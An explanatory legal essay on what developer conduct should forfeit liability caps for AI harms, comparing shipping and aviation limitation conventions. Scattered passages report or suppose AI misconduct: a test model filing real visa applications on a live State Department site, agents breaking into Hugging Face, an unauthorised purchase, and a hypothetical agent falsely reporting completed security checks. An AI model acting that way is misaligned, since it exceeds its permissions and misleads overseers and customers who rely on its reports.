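# What conduct by an AI developer should forfeit caps or safe harbours on liability

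## Liability limits, safe harbours and the mental states that can end them

A company that carelessly injures someone ordinarily owes that person the whole loss. Legislatures have made exceptions for shipowners, airlines, oil companies, nuclear operators and vaccine makers, which pay only up to a limit for certain kinds of harm or face no ordinary lawsuit. Many of these protections end if the defendant behaved badly enough or knew enough about the danger. Lawyers call this forfeiture or, in shipping, breaking the limit.

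Since 2025, American legislators have proposed comparable protection for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their models before release and regularly find unintended behaviour, so they almost always know something about the danger. A rule that removes protection from a company that "knew" therefore has to specify what counts as knowing.

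### What the protections do, and why anyone grants them

A liability cap legally limits the damages a defendant pays for an event, however large the loss. A safe harbour protects a defendant that meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. An immunity bars the claim. The categories overlap. For example, the RISE Act, a US Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, offers AI developers "conditional immunity" and sets out the conditions under the words "safe harbor eligibility". All three can be called "shields".

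Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, causes a loss of $5 billion, and the law caps its developer's liability at $500 million. The victims recover 10% of their losses and bear the other $4.5 billion themselves. If they share in proportion, a hospital that lost $20 million gets $2 million. If a court finds that the developer's state of mind forfeited the cap, the developer owes the full $5 billion, which is $4.5 billion more. If the loss were only $300 million, forfeiting the cap would not change what the developer owes.

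One argument for capping liability, even though a cap can leave victims undercompensated, is that it makes developers easier to insure. An insurer can price a $500 million policy much more easily than an unlimited one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gave an extreme example in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview: if a developer's model killed a million people, the award would exceed anything the developer could pay or any plausible insurance policy could cover. Smaller accidents are also difficult for insurers because models fail in unpredictable ways. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that this complicates foreseeability and causation, on which injury claims normally depend. A known maximum loss also makes a risky business easier for investors to finance.

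A legislature can also protect developers from liability in exchange for something. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two such trades: immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure, and a no-fault scheme, which pays victims quickly because nobody has to prove who was to blame. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, supports part of the argument for the first trade, expecting the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. But Ramakrishnan's remedy is not immunity but regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking the developer's work.

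However, caps can make developers less careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the standard argument that liability gives a company a financial reason to find and fix dangers before release. A developer that can never owe more than $500 million has less reason to spend money preventing a $5 billion accident. Weil, in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability suits AI well because its harms will probably be traceable to particular systems and their makers, but concedes that existing law already deters very large harms too weakly. A cap would weaken deterrence further, though by less if the developer could not pay the full damages anyway, because bankruptcy already limits what it pays. A company with $2 billion in assets cannot pay $5 billion, even if a court rules that it has forfeited the cap.

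### No general shield is known to be in force

As of early December 2026, no known general cap, safe harbour or immunity is in force that protects frontier developers from paying for harm caused by their models. Federal politics in the autumn of 2026 was mostly hostile to creating one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and should not get it (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he was still insisting that the government would not serve as a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). His description of the labs' request was loose. The waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed just before the testimony concerned "safety conversations" while the industry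 worked out voluntary standards, which is very different from a waiver of damages. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

Several members of Congress want to widen liability. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senators of both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats were drafting further liability bills in November, before taking control of Congress in January.

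Some enacted or proposed measures sound like liability shields but don't protect developers from claims by people their models have harmed. The "safe harbor" in Illinois's 2026 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It therefore helps a company accused of misleading the public about risk, but not one whose model has hurt someone. (A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning business*, does propose a liability shield.) Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, concentrates on transparency and creates no new liability for harm. A White House task force advised federal agencies to give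 companies that report cyber incidents in good faith at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but its advice did not cover victims' lawsuits.

That leaves developers under the ordinary law of accidents. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their makers must be. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on the makers of technology they regard as useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in how the company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. Ramakrishnan also treats negligence as the right foundation for this area, unlike much of the earlier scholarship, which preferred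 stricter rules.

### Misaligned models and the records developers keep of them

A model is misaligned when it pursues ends or uses means that its developer and users did not intend. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a mild case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. If anyone had been harmed, a court deciding what Anthropic knew in August would have wanted to know whether any employee had noticed the filings in May.

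Developers look for such behaviour with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, another whether it lies about its work when the truth would earn it a lower score. A frontier-model bill published by the New York State Senate would require the developer's testing to cover whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user. A California State Assembly committee analysis also mentions safety researchers' evidence of deception. At release, the developer reports its evaluations and safeguards in a system card. California's SB 53 makes part of this reporting compulsory. It requires a transparency report before release, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law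 Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A claimant's lawyer could use a system card as dated evidence of what the company had already seen.

### From negligence to intent

The law grades fault by how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the required standard and by the defendant's state of mind. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release an agent that manages payments for large companies. In 12 of 400 test runs, the agent falsely reported to its testers that it had completed a security check. After release, it does the same at a customer's offices, and thieves get in and cause a $5 billion loss. The rows below vary the developer's conduct and keep the harm the same.

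| Grade of fault | What a claimant has to show | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Less care than a reasonable developer would take | Staff logged the 12 runs as glitches and did not read the transcripts. A careful team would have read them. |
| Gross negligence | An extreme departure from reasonable care; many courts need no proof of awareness | The company had nobody reviewing test results at all, and gave the agent access to live payments without monitoring it. |
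| Recklessness | Going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk | The head of safety read the transcripts, saw that the agent might deceive customers at great cost, and approved the release to meet a launch date. |
| Knowledge | Awareness of the fact in question or, for harm, that it is practically certain | After release, managers saw the agent hiding failed checks from customers, understood that heavy losses were almost sure to follow, and left it running. |
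| Intent | A purpose of causing the harm | Managers wanted a rival's payment system to fail and supplied the agent to the rival for that reason. |

Harm can also happen without fault. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase. Haykel takes the episode as a sign that agents may do harm even when their design was not grossly negligent.

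Recklessness is the hardest mental state in the table to define, because courts use the word in two senses. The subjective sense requires that the defendant was aware of the risk, as the head of safety was. The objective sense requires only that the risk was obvious, whether or not anyone at the company saw it, which makes recklessness hard to tell from gross negligence. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US accident law, also accepts an intermediate form, in which the defendant knew facts that would have made the risk obvious to someone else in the same situation. On that view, an engineer who read all 12 transcripts and dismissed them could be reckless.

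Actual knowledge is what the defendant was in fact aware of. Constructive knowledge is what the defendant would have learned through reasonable inquiry, so the staff who never opened the transcripts may have had it. Wilful blindness lies between the two but much closer to actual knowledge, and courts often treat it as equivalent. An example would be a head of safety who hears about the 12 runs, believes that a longer test would probably expose a habit of lying, and cancels the test to avoid having the answer on file.

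Not every row is a sensible threshold for forfeiture. If claimants have to prove negligence to recover anything, a cap that ordinary negligence forfeits protects nobody, since a developer who wasn't negligent owes nothing anyway. If only intent forfeits the cap, it would still apply to almost any accident with a misaligned model, because developers hardly ever intend the accident. The main dispute is over the grades between gross negligence and knowledge.

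### Four choices in any forfeiture rule

After choosing a grade of fault, the drafter still has to decide what the developer must have known, who in the company must have known it, who has to prove it, and what the developer then loses.

The first question is what the developer must have known. In the invented case, the developer certainly knew that its agent had deceived testers, but it is doubtful whether it knew that the agent would deceive customers, and nobody foresaw this particular theft. If knowing that models of this kind sometimes deceive people is enough, every frontier developer, however careful, loses its protection on the day of release. Requiring the developer to have foreseen the particular failure at the particular customer would mean that protection is almost never lost. The ship and aircraft conventions lean towards this stricter requirement, since they require awareness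 that damage would probably result. Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging investigation also applies here. A rule based on actual knowledge favours developers that run fewer tests, unless it also counts constructive knowledge or wilful blindness.

A company has no mind of its own, so the law needs rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. An outside tester, a junior engineer, the head of safety and the chief executive might each have seen something different. The New York State Senate text would make large developers designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and their acts and knowledge would be natural ones to attribute to the company. Attribution is harder when knowledge is divided among teams. One team might know that the agent lies about security checks and another that it will handle live payments, while nobody knows both. American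 courts have disagreed on whether to combine such knowledge. One federal appeals court allowed it in a 1987 criminal case against the Bank of New England, but another refused in a 2010 civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation.

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is thin. In an ordinary civil case the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely true than not, but a statute can demand stronger proof or make the defendant prove that it was not at fault. This matters for AI because the developer holds the transcripts, test logs and internal messages. Missing records help the developer if the claimant has the burden of proof, but hurt it otherwise. The same concern about records led more than a dozen state attorneys general to ask OpenAI to preserve documents after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing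 AI models, in July 2026.

Claimants have some ways around missing records. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court may infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime. Both ideas help to establish negligence but do little to prove recklessness or knowledge, because a car running a red light is poor evidence of what its maker had in mind.

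Forfeiture can differ in how much protection it removes and from whom. It could remove the cap for every victim, or only for those who sued and proved the misconduct. It could instead raise the cap from $500 million to $2 billion, which would leave $3 billion of the loss with the victims. The developer, the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user may all share responsibility, and forfeiture might apply to only some of them. A cloud provider that knew nothing of the 12 test runs, for example, could reasonably keep its own cap. A claimant who defeats an immunity must still prove negligence, causation and loss in an ordinary lawsuit, whereas one who breaks a cap after establishing liability can collect the rest of the damages, so far as the developer can pay them.

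## The test for breaking the limit in the ship and aircraft conventions

Courts have applied forfeiture rules longest in shipping and aviation. Limitation conventions, treaties that cap the liability of carriers or owners, have governed both industries for about a century. To recover more than the cap, a claimant must now prove that the defendant actually knew the harm would probably happen. This test, common to both industries, is very hard to meet.

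In its 2025 judgment on the container ship MSC Flaminia, the UK Supreme Court traced the cap on shipowners' liability to the importance of maritime trade and the need to attract investment to it. The cap rises with the ship's tonnage, and everyone with a claim from the same accident shares a fund of that amount.

### From fault to awareness

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped what airlines owed on international flights but lifted the cap for "wilful misconduct", or for whatever the local court's own law treated as equivalent. Courts disagreed about what counted as wilful misconduct. The court in *Thomas Cook Group Ltd and Ors v Air Malta Ltd* (1997) quoted an English judge's 1952 explanation that a pilot was guilty of it only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. American courts also counted reckless disregard of the consequences, according to the definition in CounselStack's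 copy of *Butler v. Aeromexico*. The trial court in that case had awarded two claimants about $812,000 and $791,000 against a limit of $75,000.

The delegates who met at The Hague in 1955 to amend the convention considered three drafts, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Singapore Airlines Ltd and Another v Fujitsu Microelectronics (Malaysia) Sdn Bhd* (2000). One would have removed the cap whenever the carrier was reckless. Another would have also required that the carrier "knew or should have known" that damage could probably result. They chose the third, which required that a reckless carrier actually knew damage would probably result, so it was not enough that the carrier should have known.

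Shipowners could lose their cap more easily for another two decades. Under the 1957 shipping convention, they lost it if the accident resulted from their "actual fault or privity", a phrase similar to one still used in American law. *Limitation of Liability*, a paper on shipowners' rights, contrasts the 1957 phrase with the modern wording. Privity means roughly that the owner knew of the wrongdoing and went along with it. Fault included simple negligence. In the 1965 case of The Lady Gwendolen, the brewer Guinness lost its cap after one of its ships hit an anchored vessel in fog, because its managers had failed to notice and correct the master's habit of sailing too fast while relying on radar.

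The 1976 shipping convention replaced this with a stricter version of the aviation test. In the British foreign ministry's published text (FCDO 1990), Article 4 removes the limit only if the loss resulted from the owner's "personal act or omission" and the owner either intended "such loss" or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result".

| Convention | What ends the cap | Whose conduct counts |
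|---|---|---|
| Warsaw 1929 (air) | Wilful misconduct, or its equivalent in local law | The airline, and staff or agents doing their jobs |
| Hague 1955 (air) | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge that damage would probably result | The airline, and staff or agents doing their jobs |
| Brussels 1957 (sea) | Actual fault or privity | The owner itself |
| London 1976 (sea) | Intent to cause "such loss", or recklessness with knowledge that it would probably result | The owner itself |

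Shipowners got this protection in exchange for higher caps. The English Admiralty Court quoted the drafting papers on this exchange in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (Baker, 2026). If an insurer expects courts to break the limit often, it has to price in the uncapped loss, so it can offer full cover only if the limit is low. If courts almost never break the limit, it can cover a higher one. Victims of ordinary accidents therefore receive more than they would under the 1957 test, while victims of a careless owner lose the chance of full damages.

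The drafters set the test for breaking the limit at about the point where insurance cover ends. English marine insurance does not cover an owner's wilful misconduct, and the drafting papers described the new test as very close to that. An owner who loses the cap will therefore usually lose its insurance too, and the victims may be left with an unlimited claim against a company whose only ship has sunk.

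### Whose conduct, and what they had in mind

The requirement that the fault be "personal" is much of the reason shipowners keep their caps. On 10 March 2025 the Solong, a small container ship, ran at about 16 knots into the Stena Immaculate, an anchored tanker carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The tanker had been within radar range for over half an hour. A seaman died, and a jury convicted the Solong's master of gross negligence manslaughter. The owners conceded that their master had failed grossly in his duties, but this did not affect their cap because the master was not the owner.

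A company's "personal" conduct is the conduct of its directing mind, the people senior enough for the law to treat their decisions as the company's own. The tanker's side argued that the Solong's "designated person ashore" was part of that directing mind. Safety rules require every shipping company to appoint such a person, with direct access to top management. Baker rejected the argument because the job is to pass information to the decision-makers. The two top directors would have counted, but nobody had any basis for alleging that they knew of dangerous practices on board. Baker accepted that an owner might lose its cap if a director kept on a master known to navigate dangerously and realised that a collision would probably follow.

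The aircraft conventions are looser about whose conduct counts, since the recklessness of a pilot or a warehouse clerk can be enough to break the limit. Claimants against airlines usually fail instead because they cannot prove knowledge. In *Goldman v. Thai Airways International Ltd*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1983, a passenger was injured in turbulence after the pilot left the seat-belt sign off. The pilot had ignored his written instructions, and Lord Justice Eveleigh was prepared to call that reckless. But the airline kept its cap because nobody had shown that this pilot knew injury would probably result, and the court would not assume he knew what another pilot would have known.

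In Nugent v Michael Goss Aviation, a 2000 case about a fatal helicopter crash, two of the three judges held that actual knowledge under this test does not include background knowledge, meaning things the defendant had learned but did not have in mind at the time. The claimants had argued that a pilot's knowledge includes everything in his "store of knowledge", whether or not he was thinking of it. Lord Justice Auld required awareness, at the time of the conduct, that it would probably cause the type of damage that followed. Mr Justice Dyson saw no reason to treat a pilot who had temporarily forgotten a fact differently from one who was distracted. Lord Justice Pill had some sympathy with the claimants' argument, and said that a driver who runs a red light should not escape by claiming to have forgotten for a moment that red means stop.

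Wilful blindness is hard to fit into the test. The trial judge in Nugent treated "turning a blind eye", like negligence, as insufficient to break the limit. The Singapore judges, who followed Nugent, were more careful. They distinguished a conscious decision to put something out of one's mind from mere oversight, but did not hold that such a decision would be enough.

Claimants can meet this test without a confession, because judges can infer awareness from the facts. Qantas lost its cap in an Australian case after its staff left cartons on open tarmac in heavy rain for about eight hours. Each carton carried an umbrella symbol, rain was forecast, similar shipments had suffered the same damage before, and Qantas called no witness to explain what had happened. In another case, the skipper and part-owner of a fishing boat, the Saint Jacques II, repeatedly took it the wrong way through a shipping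 lane in the Dover Strait. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, the court thought the danger so obvious that a trial judge could infer that he knew a collision would probably result. Inferring that he knew is different from holding that he ought to have known, although the difference is small when the risk is glaring.

### How likely, and which loss

The Singapore case turned on the word "probably", and its facts closely resemble the position of a developer with test statistics. One of seven packages of computer chips disappeared from a crowded, understaffed cargo centre in Kuala Lumpur. The trial judge broke the cap because the operator left misplaced packages where staff found them and must have known that this practice would lead to losses. The Court of Appeal reversed. Each day the centre handled about 14,000 pieces and recorded at most 10 reports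 of loss or damage, a rate of about 0.07%. Its managers knew that some packages would probably go missing, but not that this one probably would. The judges added that it is not enough to know that damage would probably follow if some further risk materialised.

The dispute over "such loss" is whether the defendant must foresee the particular loss or only a kind of loss. It arose after a container ship hit the berthed Leerort. The CML CMI Database records that the claimants argued that foresight of any damage to property sufficed. The English Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2001. Lord Phillips said that the owner must foresee the very loss that occurred, which in a collision meant hitting that ship. He conceded it was "perhaps arguable" that foreseeing a collision with some other ship would be enough.

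Baker chose that alternative in the Solong case. Suppose an owner orders his crew to ram another vessel during a fishing dispute. On Lord Phillips's preferred reading, the owner might lose his cap only if he knew which vessel they would hit. Baker could see no reason for that distinction, since the conduct is uninsurable either way, and so read "such loss" to mean that type of loss. This seems right, and it makes the Singapore reasoning harder to defend. If the victim's identity doesn't matter, managers who are certain that some packages will disappear every week know that this type of loss will result. They would still keep their cap unless they were also reckless.

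A "type" of loss can be quite specific. In *Holyhead Marina Ltd v Farrer & Ors (Emma)* (2020, National Archives), a storm had broken up a Welsh marina and damaged 89 boats. The marina's directors knew that storms did minor damage there. The judge thought it most improbable that they had known damage on this scale was likely, but he narrowly allowed the boat owners' case to go to trial. According to the CML CMI Database, Canadian judges reasoned similarly when heavy equipment toppled during loading onto a barge. They found that the companies responsible did not actually know that a combination of factors, including the unexpected way the equipment was handled, would probably tip it over.

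### The courts that broke the limit

By Baker's count, a claimant has broken the 1976 limit at trial in England only once, over the Atlantik Confidence, which sank off Oman in 2013 with a cargo of steel. The cargo's insurer claimed about €10.2 million, while the cap for all claimants together was about £7.3 million. After 29 days of hearings, Teare (2016) found in *Kairos Shipping Ltd & Anor v Enka & Co LLC & Ors* that the master and chief engineer had sunk the ship on purpose, at the request of the shipowner's sole shareholder.

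Nobody had inspected the wreck, so the case rested on circumstantial evidence. The owner's office had told the master to change course into deep water, and the next day he held an unscheduled abandon-ship drill. A fire then broke out, and the engine room and two ballast tanks flooded, all in quick succession. The shareholder's companies were in financial trouble, and he lied about where the $22 million of insurance money had gone. Because the accusation amounted to fraud, Teare required proof not far short of the criminal standard. The shareholder must have known that the cargo would go down with the ship, so he had intended that loss too.

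In January 2016, by contrast, the Spanish Supreme Court denied the cap to the owner of the Prestige, a tanker that broke up off Galicia in 2002 and polluted the coasts of Spain and France. The case came under a separate convention on oil pollution, whose exception uses the same words as Article 4. The court also held the master criminally liable and made the owner's insurer liable up to the policy limit of $1 billion, according to the IOPC Funds (2016), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of oil spills. A lower court had imposed no civil liability.

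Accounts of the court's reasoning differ. According to Steamship Mutual, a shipowners' insurer, the court found that the master was reckless to sail an overloaded, 26-year-old ship in extremely poor condition, and applied the same exception to the owner. On that account, the court no longer required personal conduct by the owner. But according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court found that the owner itself had consciously disregarded serious environmental risks. That would meet the requirement of personal conduct, though knowing of a serious risk falls short of knowing that damage is probable. The International Chamber of Shipping's *ICS Strongly Criticises ‘Prestige’ Judgement by Spanish Supreme Court* (2016) objected that the judgment had overturned a lower court that had heard the evidence.

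French courts have moved furthest from the English approach. Since Emery v Sabena, a 1967 aviation case, France's highest civil court has read the Hague wording objectively, asking what a competent carrier would have realised in the circumstances. French judges have applied similar reasoning to ships under the domestic concept of inexcusable fault (*faute inexcusable*). This reading is hard to reconcile with the drafting history, since the delegates in 1955 considered and rejected a "should have known" version. However, it does help when a crash kills the crew and nobody can testify to what the pilot was thinking.

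Gard, a Norwegian marine insurer, also mentions a Greek case in which the owner lost its cap because the master was reckless. Insurers and shipowners responded to such rulings by lobbying for an official interpretation. In December 2021 the treaty states adopted three resolutions at the assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The resolutions, listed in IMO's *Unified Interpretation on the test for breaking the owner's right to limit*, declare the limit "virtually unbreakable" and set the required fault above gross negligence, at the level where fault stops being insurable. The test requires both recklessness and knowledge, and the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant.

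Baker treated the resolution on the 1976 convention as an agreement between the treaty's parties that a court must take into account. The resolutions still leave open who in a company counts as the shipowner, and a court that believed the *InforMEA* version of the Prestige facts could accept the official interpretation and still look for personal fault.

### Death and injury under the Montreal Convention

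Aviation has since abandoned this test for its most important claims, including those for passengers' deaths. Warsaw's limit for a passenger's death was 125,000 gold francs, worth about $8,300, and the Hague amendment only doubled it. Limits that low gave bereaved families strong reason to try to prove wilful misconduct or conscious recklessness, and airlines strong reason to contest it.

The Montreal Convention of 1999 removed the overall cap on liability for passengers' death and bodily injury. If an accident on board, or during boarding or disembarking, kills or injures a passenger, the airline is strictly liable for proven losses up to a threshold. Since 28 December 2024, that threshold has been 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger, or a little over $200,000. (The special drawing right is a unit based on a basket of currencies.) The airline must also pay losses above the threshold,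 without limit, unless it proves that the damage was not due to negligence or other wrongdoing by the airline or its staff, or that a third party was solely to blame. A passenger's own negligence can reduce the award both above and below the threshold.

Suppose a passenger's losses come to 500,000 units. The airline pays the first 151,880 even if it did nothing wrong, and the other 348,120 unless it proves it was not at fault. The court doesn't need to establish what the pilot was thinking, and gaps in the evidence hurt the airline, which holds the maintenance records and training files. The old test still applies to delay and baggage, but the cap on cargo claims can no longer be broken.

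### Should a limit be this hard to break?

The best argument for the nearly unbreakable limit is the higher cap that comes with it. If the cap is high enough, few victims need to break it. Most accidents involve nothing worse than negligence, and their victims gain from a larger fund that an insurer will reliably pay. They also avoid years of litigation about the defendant's state of mind.

Claimants got other benefits from the bargain too. British delegates at The Hague defended the strict test by arguing that passengers and cargo owners could recover up to the limit without proving negligence. The Singapore judges pointed out that the owner of the missing chips could have obtained a higher limit by declaring their value and paying a supplement. A hospital whose network an AI agent damages has no contract with the developer in which to declare a value. If the hospital must also prove negligence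 to recover anything up to the cap, a statute that copied Article 4 would give the developer a shipowner's protection without much of what claimants received in return.

Under a subjective test, defendants also benefit from not knowing about a risk. Guinness lost its cap because its managers should have noticed what their ship's master was doing. Under the 1976 wording, it would almost certainly have kept the cap because they had not noticed. This is tolerable in shipping partly because inspectors, classification societies and insurers check ships whether or not the owner wants to know about problems. Frontier AI systems get far less independent checking.

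English judges have also doubted that defendants knew because the defendants themselves stood to suffer, but this reason applies less well to AI developers. Lord Phillips observed that an owner who expects a collision must also expect damage to his own ship. Lord Justice Auld made a similar point about a pilot, who would have to foresee his own death, as did the Holyhead judge about two directors whose livelihood was the marina. A developer whose agent loses a customer's money may face lawsuits and embarrassment, but its model will keep running, so it is easier to believe that the company would knowingly take that sort of risk.

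### A developer that knows its models sometimes misbehave

Suppose Article 4 protected the developer of the payments agent that lied in 12 of 400 test runs, and the claimants had to break a $500 million cap to recover the rest of their $5 billion loss.

Claimants would first struggle to prove that the act or omission was the company's "personal" one. If only an engineer read the transcripts, the company probably keeps its cap. A head of safety with direct access to the chief executive looks rather like the Solong's designated person ashore. The head of safety's conduct would count as the company's only if the company had given that person real authority over the release. Under the aviation wording, any employee's recklessness and knowledge would be enough, which removes this obstacle but leaves the others.

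Suppose that the head of safety had that authority and recklessly approved the release after reading the transcripts. The head of safety still would not have known that such loss would *probably* result. The 3% failure rate is about forty times the rate in the Kuala Lumpur warehouse, but it measures false reports in testing. A false report could lead to a $5 billion theft only if a customer relied on it and thieves found the gap. The Singapore judges' point about further risks and the Canadian ruling on combined causes both favour the developer.

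Baker's reading of "such loss" helps the claimants a little. They would not have to show that the head of safety foresaw this customer or these thieves. It should be enough that the head of safety expected that false security reports would probably let criminals steal large sums from some customer. Thousands of runs a day make a failure somewhere much more likely, but the claimants would still have to show that the person in charge understood this. General awareness that models of this kind sometimes lie would not be nearly enough.

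On these facts, the developer would most likely pay $500 million. An objective reading like the French one would give the claimants a better chance, since a court could ask what a competent developer would have concluded from the 12 transcripts. A Montreal-style rule would change the outcome more, because the developer would owe each victim's losses up to a fixed amount regardless of fault, and the rest unless it proved that it had tested and released the agent with reasonable care. The developer would clearly lose its cap under Article 4 only if the people running the company left the agent in service after realising that serious thefts would probably follow.

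Claimants might never see the evidence they need to break the limit. The owners of the Stena Immaculate asked for their case to continue at least until the Solong's owners had disclosed their documents. The judge, Baker, refused because the Stena Immaculate's owners had no basis yet for saying that any director knew of the danger. A claimant against an AI developer could at least start from the system card, though it would probably not show what the person who approved the release expected to happen.

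## The American shipowners' statute and the Baltimore bridge collapse

The United States never joined the 1957 or 1976 shipping conventions. Its courts still apply the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which Congress passed to protect shipowners from ruin and attract investment to American shipping. The American cap is usually much lower than the conventions' caps, but owners lose it much more easily.

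The Act limits what an owner pays to the value of the ship plus "pending freight", which includes what the owner has earned for the voyage. Courts value the ship as it stands after the accident, according to UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, a guide from a shipowners' insurer. The cap therefore tends to be lower after a worse accident, and an owner whose ship sinks may owe almost nothing. The owner's liability insurance doesn't raise the cap.

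Under the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability*, the cap covers only losses that happened "without the privity or knowledge of the owner". For most large seagoing ships, the Code also raises the part of the fund for death and injury claims to $420 per ton of the ship if it would otherwise be too small.

### Two steps of proof

The owner usually starts the case by asking a federal court to limit its liability, and the court then requires everyone with a claim to bring it there. According to Maritime Professional's *The Baltimore Bridge Incident Challenges the Future of Maritime Law*, the claimants must first prove that negligence, or a defect that made the ship unseaworthy, caused the accident. If they cannot prove this, the owner pays nothing.

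If they succeed, the owner must then prove that it lacked privity or knowledge of the fault that caused the accident, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* explains. An owner that can't prove this pays the whole loss. The claimants in the Solong case had no evidence about the directors, but an American owner would have had to supply that evidence.

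"Knowledge" in the American statute includes constructive knowledge. In 1978 a federal appeals court considered the case of a tug whose oil barge had hit a rock in the Hudson River. It held that an owner's knowledge includes whatever the owner or its superintendent had the means to discover and should have discovered. That is much easier to prove than the awareness that the 1976 convention requires.

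The Supreme Court settled the main rule on whose negligence counts against a company in *Coryell v. Phipps* (1943). The company loses its cap if the negligent person was an executive, manager or superintendent whose authority covered the part of the business where the loss arose. That person need not be a director or run the whole company.

A shipowner usually keeps the cap when a helmsman makes a wrong turn, provided the owner chose a competent crew and equipped the ship properly. But claimants can often trace a crew member's error to failures by managers on shore. In 1980 the freighter Summit Venture knocked down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people. Its owner lost the cap because it could not show that it had properly trained the master and crew. An owner can also lose the cap through poor maintenance or supervision, since managers are responsible for finding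 out whether the crew follows safe procedures.

The Code is stricter on owners when the claim is for death or injury. It treats the owner as knowing whatever the master, superintendent or managing agent knew at or before the start of the voyage. If the seaman's family sued in an American court, the court would therefore treat the owner as knowing what the Solong's master knew before sailing.

These rules give judges a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have generally looked for the owner's complicity or personal participation, but have also called the standard "somewhat elusive".

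### The Dali

The Dali, a 984-foot container ship, lost power twice while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) gives an estimated replacement cost of $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

Within a week of the collapse, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They valued the undamaged ship at up to $90 million, subtracted $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, and added about $1.2 million in freight. The proposed limit was less than 1% of the $5 billion total loss that prosecutors later alleged.

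If the claims for death and injury had come to $100 million and all the others to $5 billion, a proportional share of the fund would have given the bereaved and injured less than $900,000 in total. The Dali measures about 95,000 gross tons, so the $420 rule would have raised their part to about $40 million. Everyone else would have shared the remaining $42.8 million of the original fund, less than one cent for every dollar lost.

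The investigators traced the first blackout to a loose wire in a switchboard. A label on the wire had stopped it from going fully into its connector. The second blackout involved a flushing pump, meant for cleaning fuel pipes. For at least seven months, the crew had used it to supply fuel to two generators, because preparing the proper pumps would have taken several days of cleaning. Unlike those pumps, the flushing pump did not restart automatically after a power cut. Someone had to go two decks down and restart it by hand. The ship hit the bridge just over four minutes after the first blackout.

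In May 2026 a court unsealed an indictment of two Synergy companies and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the Dali's technical superintendent, a shore-based official responsible for the ship. The U.S. Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* describes the charges, which are still unproven and differ from the investigators' findings on the points that matter most for the cap.

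| Issue | What the NTSB found | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| The pump's effect | It caused the second blackout, but not the first | With the proper pumps, the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge |
| What managers on shore knew | They did not know how the crew was using the pump | Nair falsely told investigators that he did not know |
| The company's records | Two inspection reports contained photographs of the pump, without notes | Defendants removed references to the pump from documents, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Operator and Supervisor of Dali on Multiple Criminal Charges* (2026) |

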